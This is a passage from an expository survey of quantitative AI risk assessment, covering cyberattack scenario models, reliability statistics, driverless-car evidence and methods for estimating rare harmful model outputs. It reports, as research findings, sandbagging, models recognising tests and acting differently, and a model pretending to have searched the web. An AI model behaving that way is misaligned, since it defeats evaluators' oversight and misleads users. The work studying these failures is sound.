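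300 × 2 × 10% × $5 million = $300 million a year

The uplift, or added risk from AI, is $200 million a year. The sixth step is to combine the experts' answers while preserving their uncertainty.

### How ranges change the answer

For each parameter, every expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The analyst then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each parameter, choosing likelier values more often, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly damage. The computer repeats this thousands of times. The share of results above $1 billion is the estimated probability that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

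Suppose the experts are sure that each attacker will make two attempts a year but unsure about the other three parameters. For each of those, they give a 50% chance to their best guess, a 25% chance to half of it and a 25% chance to double it. One draw might be 600 attackers, a 5% success rate and $10 million in damage per success, which comes to $600 million a year. This example has only 27 combinations, so anyone can work out the exact probabilities by hand.

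| Yearly damage | Probability |
|---|---|
| $75 million or less | 11% |
| $150 million to $600 million | 78% |
| $1.2 billion or more | 11% |

With ranges, the average is $427 million instead of $300 million, because doubling a figure adds more than halving it takes away. Ranges can also change whether an AI model meets a risk limit. Suppose the limit allows at most a 10% chance that damage exceeds $1 billion a year. The model passes easily if it is judged by the single figure of $300 million, but it fails when the ranges are used, because the probability is then 10.9%.

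Murray and colleagues use smooth curves instead of three separate values. Each curve runs from a to b with its peak at m, and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an attack would most likely cause $5 million in damage, but could cause as little as $1 million or as much as $27 million, the mean is (1 + 20 + 27)/6 = $8 million. An expert who sets a higher maximum therefore raises the mean, even if the most likely value stays the same.

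These ranges express uncertainty about the average yearly damage and don't include variation from year to year. An attack that succeeds once a century and causes $10 billion in damage averages $100 million a year, the same as the baseline above, but in most years it causes no damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total where rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately. Touzet and colleagues, whose survey of five industries laid the groundwork for the method, would go further and require firm guarantees against events that are unacceptable at any probability. They would use probability estimates for other risks.

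### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing (sending fraudulent messages to steal money or passwords) to espionage by the most capable states. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. These experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because the work is slow. Each expert had to estimate ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, then revise all 50 estimates. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* puts the cost of this one scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates in the role of five invented security experts.

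The team compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025, when the leading systems could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. AI at that level raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur phishing scenario. The estimates were much higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task on both benchmarks.

The team works out how much each parameter contributes to an increase by comparing the logarithms of the factors by which the parameters changed. In the invented ransomware scenario, the number of attackers grew by a factor of 1.5 and the probability of success by a factor of 2, so damage tripled. The growth in attackers accounts for log 1.5 / log 3 = 37% of the increase, and the higher probability of success for the other 63%. In the real study, no single parameter dominated across the nine scenarios.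 This matters for safeguards because measures against skilled attackers would do little in a scenario where AI mainly attracts new attackers.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. Claude's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The researchers found a second cause. When the baseline range had a long tail, Claude often answered with a narrower, more symmetrical range, which lowered the mean. For example, if Claude replaced the range of $1 million to $27 million above with $3 million to $7 million and kept the best guess at $5 million, the mean would drop from $8 million to $5 million. At least part of the fall is therefore an error of method, and the same error may have hidden some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

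The team could compare Claude with the human experts only on the small-business scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, so it depended heavily on a minority of very bad outcomes. Nobody knows whether the humans or Claude came closer to the truth, but most of the study's results would probably have been higher if people had made the estimates.

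The human answers had problems too. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group has reason to be less certain and give a wider range, but the correlation between disagreement and width averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. One expert set a parameter at a third of its baseline value even though attackers now had AI, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

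They expect the models to be more useful for finding weak points. In the small-business scenario, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining higher access rights than at spreading to other computers. With the AI of late 2025, spreading is the harder step. A company that knows this can decide whether to strengthen its defenses against spreading, which still work, or repair its access controls, which AI has weakened.

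### Asking for the total instead

Experts can also estimate the final harm directly. Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed experts about an AI capability that would make it easier to create worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high if the capability were widely available. Their median estimate of expected damage was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

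In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader named Fabien argues that having experts estimate the total directly is more accurate than multiplying many small estimates. More people will attempt attacks if they become more profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses grow. An expert who estimates the total can allow for both effects, but the SaferAI models leave them out. Fabien adds that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that the organisers have hidden this disagreement by choosing the structure themselves.

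The SaferAI researchers reply that experts asked a broad question often have different scenarios in mind, so some of their disagreement is only apparent. They also cite older studies in which breaking a question down improved the answers, though they concede these may not apply to models like theirs. They hope to use both methods and check one against the other, which seems best. A direct estimate doesn't show which safeguard to adopt, but if it is ten times the scenario model's result, the analyst knows to look for a step missing from the model.

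### Networks, bands and insurers

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows show what influences what. Each node has probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When evidence about one node arrives, a computer uses Bayes' theorem to revise the probabilities of the others.

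For example, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can write phishing emails as well as an expert. If it can, losses from phishing have a 60% chance of doubling, and if it can't, they have a 10% chance. The overall probability of doubling is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. A company then sends AI-written test emails to its staff, and most of them click. The analyst considers this result 80% likely if AI writes as well as an expert and 10% likely otherwise. The probability that AI has expert skill rises to

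0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

and the probability that losses double rises from 25% to 49%. A regulator who had decided to act at one in three would now have to do so.

Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations typically need historical data. But the SaferAI team ran its simulations on ranges estimated by experts and also drew its scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two methods are closer than this preference suggests. They differ more in what they include, since Jackson and colleagues start from a risk threshold and add everything that affects it, including defences.

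An experiment they cite shows why a risk model shouldn't treat defences as fixed. Fully automated phishing emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click, about the same as emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested in the same study, detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If every inbox had a filter that good, people would click on only about 1.5% of the automated emails (54% × 2.75%).

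Larger networks need many more numbers. If a node depends on five others with four possible states each, the analyst has to supply probabilities for 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a method that requires less precision. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, assessors multiply the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone then misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. They place the result in a band that spans roughly a factor of ten or more. Assessors also search for hazards using a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, access and areas of impact, which makes them less likely to model only familiar attacks. Bands suit risks where experts can't distinguish 1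 in 2,000 from 1 in 5,000, but they are too coarse to measure most uplift. In the ransomware scenario, AI triples the damage from $100 million to $300 million, and both figures could fall in the same band of $100 million to $1 billion.

A third proposal borrows from insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, American insurers have to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. The 2024 exercise described a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate team of underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The teams would repeat this regularly so that they imagine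 more of the possible disasters over time.

Carpenter and colleagues build on a standard insurance formula in which the number of events N and the loss from each event Z are both random:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

This accounts for the role of chance in a particular year, which the SaferAI simulations leave out. In the mathematical model, inventing and evaluating scenarios gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, provided that it does not cost too much. However, the precedent supports only the half of the proposal that concerns estimating losses. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers assumed that the bomb had exploded and estimated what it would cost them. They know which buildings and workers they cover in Atlanta, but they have no comparable records from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

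### Where the estimates go wrong

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the weaknesses of all these methods. One weakness is that no team can model every scenario. The paper suggests that many current estimates are therefore lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can show that a developer has exceeded a limit, but not that the developer has stayed within it.

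The total from the cyber models may not even be a lower bound, because their simplifications push the estimates in both directions. Analysts who use Bayesian networks normally add a "leak", a small probability for routes to harm that nobody has listed, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other". Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which pushes the estimates down. But the estimates also rest on the assumptions that defenders would not improve their defences and that every attacker could get past the AI developer's safeguards, which push them up. In the ransomware scenario, safeguards that stopped half of the attackers from getting any help would cut the uplift from $200 million to $100 million.

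Most models also treat their parameters as independent. According to the workshop paper, this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The ransomware scenario shows how much these relationships can matter. Suppose its three uncertain parameters always move together, so that all three are low, match the best guess, or are high.

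| | Average yearly damage | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses only | $300 million | none |
| Independent ranges | $427 million | 11% |
| Ranges that move together | $759 million | 25% |

The range for each parameter is the same in the last two rows. The SaferAI team accounts for some of the relationships between parameters by drawing all the parameters in each round from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every parameter produces some very bad outcomes. Modelling the relationships directly would require up to 45 more estimates, and poor estimates could make the result less accurate.

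Errors in testing can affect every parameter at once. Testers may fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the model may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Every estimate that relies on the test would then be too low in every scenario. This is a common-cause failure, like the mechanic's mistake with both reactor pumps.

Benchmarks are a poor substitute for real use even when the results are accurate. Phishing depends on deceiving people, but the cyber study had no suitable benchmark for that, so the experts had to work from hacking tasks. Some complained that a task had little to do with the step they were estimating. Participants in the workshop also worried that AI models may detect when someone is testing them.

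Trials with people come closer to real use, but they leave other gaps. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and using a language model made little difference to their plans. The result applies only to the AI models of that time and to planning, not to laboratory work. Even a perfect trial would not measure how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti (2025) has worked on converting such results into estimates of risk. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti asked, among other things, how much the probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

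Historical data are also getting harder to use. Public records of software flaws and attacks seldom note whether AI played a part. As more criminals routinely use AI, analysts will have fewer recent attacks without it for estimating a baseline. The workshop paper concludes that analysts may eventually have to measure uplift in trials with recruited participants.

### Checking a model before the harm happens

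Flood forecasters can check their predictions against records of past floods, but the catastrophes people fear from AI have not happened. As with Kaplan's mice, a record with no events rules out only high rates. If a scenario model implied one large biological attack every two years on average, the chance of ten years without one would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so the model would almost certainly be wrong. If it implied one every 1,000 years, the chance would be 99%.

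Analysts can still test parts of a model by comparing its figures for a single step with the results of a trial, or by publishing predictions in advance. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, there will be a substantial rise in ransomware attacks in which criminals both lock a company's files and threaten to publish them. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice, so its absence would indicate an error in the model. Even this test is imperfect, because AI and criminals' habits change at the same time. SaferAI had not yet compared any of its models with real incident data when it published *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

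Analysts can also vary each parameter to see whether the conclusion changes. If doubling a figure barely affects the result, an error in it does little harm. The workshop participants recommended building several models with different structures, as climate scientists do, and comparing the results. Agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share a mistake, such as relying on the same misleading benchmark.

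How much checking a scenario model needs depends on what it is used for. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that two models can give different damage estimates and still lead to the same choice of safeguard. In the ransomware scenario, suppose a developer can stop its AI model from helping attackers either get into a network or take control. The first safeguard returns the chance of getting in to 50% and cuts the damage from $300 million to $188 million. The second returns the chance of taking control to 40% and cuts the damage only to $240 million. The first is better whether there are 150 attackers or 600, because the number of attackers changes both results in the same proportion. But if the limit is $200 million a year, the first safeguard is enough with 300 attackers and far from enough with 600.

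## Showing by tests and operating records that a limit is met

A scenario model estimates a risk. To show that a system stays below a limit, an assessor also needs evidence from the system itself. The simplest kind is a long run of tests or ordinary use without a failure.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and no trial affects the next. A trial might be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or a conversation. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean run becomes less likely as p grows, so an assessor who has seen one can rule out large values of p. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

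(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper confidence bound. After 1,000 conversations with no failures, the bound is 3 in 1,000. With one failure in n conversations, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and with two, to 6.3/n.

Demonstrating aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. Limits on worldwide catastrophes are even harder to demonstrate, because there is only one world to observe. Showing from the record alone that a catastrophe has a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without one.

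### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers have looked for ways to avoid such long tests. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the main ones in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and concluded that none makes the test practical. Running many copies at once shortens the test only in proportion to the number of copies. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

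Programmers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation level. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

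Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early and the rest rarely cause any. In a study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of faults fixed is therefore a poor guide to reliability.

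A third approach is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

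Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The exception does not apply to a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs every second.

Assessors rarely start from nothing, however. They may know that the design is simple or that the developer has a good record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much such knowledge is worth. In the simplest form of their model, prior evidence counts as b hours of failure-free running. After t₀ clean hours of testing, the chance of a further t hours without a failure is

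(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

With no prior evidence, b is zero, and 1,000 hours without failure give a 50% chance of another 1,000. If an assessor can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to show a 50% chance of a million more without failure, they must start with evidence equivalent to 999,000 hours without failure, so nearly all the confidence comes from what they believed before the test.

Evidence strong enough to show that a system meets the strictest limits is hard to find. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short, even assuming that it closely resembles the earlier ones. A good record and a clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but they don't add the several orders of magnitude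 that the strictest limits require.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, upheld this conclusion but rejected the fixed numerical ceiling that some readers had taken from it. The level testers can demonstrate varies by system, and faster computers let them simulate much longer runs. Doubts about the test itself then become the main constraint. If there is a 1% chance that the test equipment would miss the relevant failures, more hours without a failure add almost nothing to the assessor's confidence once it reaches about 99%. Where a strict limit cannot be proven, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a looser one, at least early in a system's life, which seems more honest than keeping a strict limit that nobody can check.

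### Driving

Driving is the AI task that assessors can measure best, because crashes are common enough to count and human drivers provide a comparison. Deaths are still rare per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe:

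3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because the assessor would have to wait for about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

The safer human drivers are, the more miles driverless cars must drive to show that they are at least as safe. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. At those rates, driverless cars would need to drive 222 million miles without a death in the United States and 576 million in the United Kingdom.

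Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published a long enough record to support firm conclusions about injuries. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo researchers, covered 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. It compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were all significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

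The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's published total was 127 million miles by September 2025. Even if nobody had died in a crash over those miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one death per 42 million miles, which is worse than the human rate. An assessor could reasonably argue that, for ordinary crashes, a car that causes far fewer serious injuries will probably cause fewer deaths too. But Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty software update could invalidate such predictions, and a record built up before the update would not reveal the fault.

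Much of the dispute over such comparisons concerns which human drivers to use. Koopman and Widen imagine a new driverless car on empty city streets in fair weather. Its makers compare it with the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow, on dangerous country roads or drunk. Road type alone can make a large difference. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. Matching the roads and places, as the Waymo study did, removes part of this problem. Reporting can bias the comparison against driverless cars, because human drivers often don't tell the police about minor crashes, while driverless-taxi companies must report many of theirs to regulators.

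Koopman and Widen describe a further problem, which they call a "risk subsidy". Suppose a manufacturer fits a car with automatic emergency braking and a computer driver that is slightly worse than a person. The car may still beat the national average, because most older cars lack the braking system, but it would be safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of an automation feature that requires human supervision, in which early adopters' estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off. To isolate the effect of the computer driver, an assessor should compare it with people driving equally well-equipped cars.

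Koopman and Widen regard beating the human average as necessary but not sufficient. They would also require that driverless cars do not shift risk onto vulnerable people, do not drive negligently, follow industry safety standards, have no feature that regulators consider unreasonably dangerous, and avoid serious ethical and equity problems. In one of their hypothetical cases, total deaths fall by half, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining deaths happen because the cars roll through stop signs.

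Some of these conditions are easier to check than the average. Testers can see that a car habitually rolls through stop signs long before anyone has reliable figures on deaths. It is harder to show statistically that particular groups are protected. If pedestrians account for a sixth of road deaths, showing that they are no worse off takes six times as many miles as showing it for everyone together.

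Total risk grows with the size of the fleet. If a million cars each use a driver-assistance system for 1,000 hours, and the system just meets a limit of one death per billion hours, there is a 63% chance of at least one death. *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, proposes a stricter target under which manufacturers would expect no critical event in the whole fleet over the product's life. The target would count violations of safety goals instead of accidents and give less weight to less critical violations.

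Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the comparison, but the Act doesn't give a crash rate for careful drivers. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. In the United States, federal regulators in 2025 relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles against equipment standards. They have also required companies to report crashes since 2021, and states decide whether driverless cars need a permit. The American approach therefore produces most of its evidence after the cars are on the road.

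### Right once and right every time

A general-purpose model does so many kinds of work that one failure rate can't describe it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answer 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly, four times each, the five best averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%.

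If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only 0.97^16 = 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

A model's result on one wording is weak evidence of its result on another. When any of the 12 best models made an error in a group of four variants, it usually got only one variant wrong. Different models also tend to fail on the same variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. As with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, a developer who uses one model to check another will therefore catch fewer errors than if the models failed independently.

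Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so these scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. Zhao argues that any claim about reliability has to specify the users and how often they bring each kind of task. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like the first set and 10% like the second, GPT-4o would answer 87% correctly. With the opposite mix, it would answer 59% correctly.

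In Zhao's example of a claim that an assessor could test, a company accepts a particular version of a customer-service model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. By the 3/n rule, about 120 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. With one failure, about 190 would be needed. In either case, the conversations would have to match the disputes real customers bring. Limits this modest are easy to check, and testing becomes impractical only when the limit is very strict.

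### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Strict limits matter because people send language models billions of queries a day. A tester who sees no harmful output in a million responses can claim that the rate is at most 3 in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 harmful outputs per billion queries. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates that are too low to measure directly.

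One way to show that a limit is met is to extrapolate from tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful output, even when the probability was tiny, and then how the worst prompt's probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the output one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then produce the output about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60.

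When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and about a third of forecasts were too low. The forecasts use only the ten worst test prompts, so an unlucky sample can distort them. They also assume that prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt.

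Another way is to make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more readily. They weighted each answer by how much less likely the unaltered model was to give it. Suppose the unaltered model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered one gives it half the time. Each harmful answer then counts on average as (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/5,000 of a failure. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful, the estimate is

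250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, but it requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt in harmless-looking ways could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one prompt may be badly wrong for a similar one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to the questions instead of the answers. In a set of school mathematics problems whose details could be varied, a small share of the possible inputs caused failures far more often than the rest, so the tester could sample those inputs more heavily and reweight the results.

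Outsiders can't alter a closed model, but they can estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. They kept the prompts with the longest answers, generated similar ones and repeated the process. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and after two stages 30% of the prompts produce answers over the chosen length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. However, a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, so Eshra and colleagues offer their figures for comparing models, not for estimating how often users would see the behaviour.

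Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model and had its successor write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, predicted how often each would occur after release, and later compared the predictions with the actual rates. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

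For GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It was more useful where rates did change substantially, and it usually predicted the direction correctly. Its main advantage over the other methods is that the developer can check every prediction after release. It still can't reliably find the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including one.

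### When a clean record misleads

All these estimates depend on how closely the test trials resemble future ones. If the resemblance is poor, running more trials tightens the bound but does not correct it.

The most common mismatch is between test cases and real use. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt, and not its meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Related trials also carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose a tester collects 2,000 clean replies from 100 conversations of 20 replies each, and the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.5. A standard correction gives

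2,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 190 independent trials

The bound then rises from 0.15% to 1.6%.

Adversaries cause a different problem because they search for inputs that fail. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. An attacker can also ask repeatedly, and can change the wording between attempts. Each trial should therefore be a whole attempt by a skilled person, which may take days, rather than a single prompt.

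Developers also keep changing their models. The system people use includes the model, hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and a change to any of them can alter its behaviour. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, though changes to the hidden instructions may explain part of this. Driverless cars pose the same difficulty, since a company that adds up miles across several software versions has not tested any one version over the total distance.

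Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. This doesn't prove that the model acts differently when it recognises a test. But in tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, the model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 1% to 27% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. With replayed conversations, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

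| Problem | Sign of it | What an assessor can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases differ from use | The failure rate changes when the assessor reweights the cases to match usage records | The bound holds for the mix of tasks tested |
| Adversaries choose the inputs | Attacks succeed more often as testers get more time, skill or attempts | Testers of a stated skill failed within a stated time |
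| The model changes | The same set of tests gives different results from one month to the next | The bound holds for the version tested, until the next change |
| The model behaves differently under test | Its reasoning mentions a test, or failures are more common in use | The result describes its behaviour in tests only |

Even a limited claim can serve as one step in a scenario model. In the earlier biological example, the AI model with a virologist's knowledge added five times as much risk as the limit allowed, so the developer's safeguards must stop at least 80% of attempts. If 14 skilled testers all fail to get past the safeguards, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that they meet this requirement, because safeguards that stopped only 80% of attempts would stop all 14 testers just under 5% of the time (0.8^14). The claim holds only if the testers are as capable and persistent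 as real attackers. With 500 attackers a year instead of 50, the safeguards must stop at least 98% of attempts, and the developer needs 149 failed attempts instead of 14 for the same confidence.

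## Weighing the cost of AI safety measures against the harm they prevent

A developer that wants 149 failed attacks as evidence for its safeguards has to pay skilled people to attempt the attacks. Whether this is worth the cost depends on how much harm the safeguards prevent. For AI as a whole, the amount worth spending on safety in one economist's model ranges from nothing to more than a fifth of national income. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about how far the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

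### Jones's case for spending more

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what the United States should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, though Jones doesn't argue that this was the right amount.

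The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so Jones needs a model of how much risk money can remove. In the model, society spends a share s of its income on safety every year for T years. AI then either kills everyone or does not, and the probability that it does is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(T·s)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk, ten years to prepare, and one half for both φ and ξ. Spending could then remove at most half the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

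At these values, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

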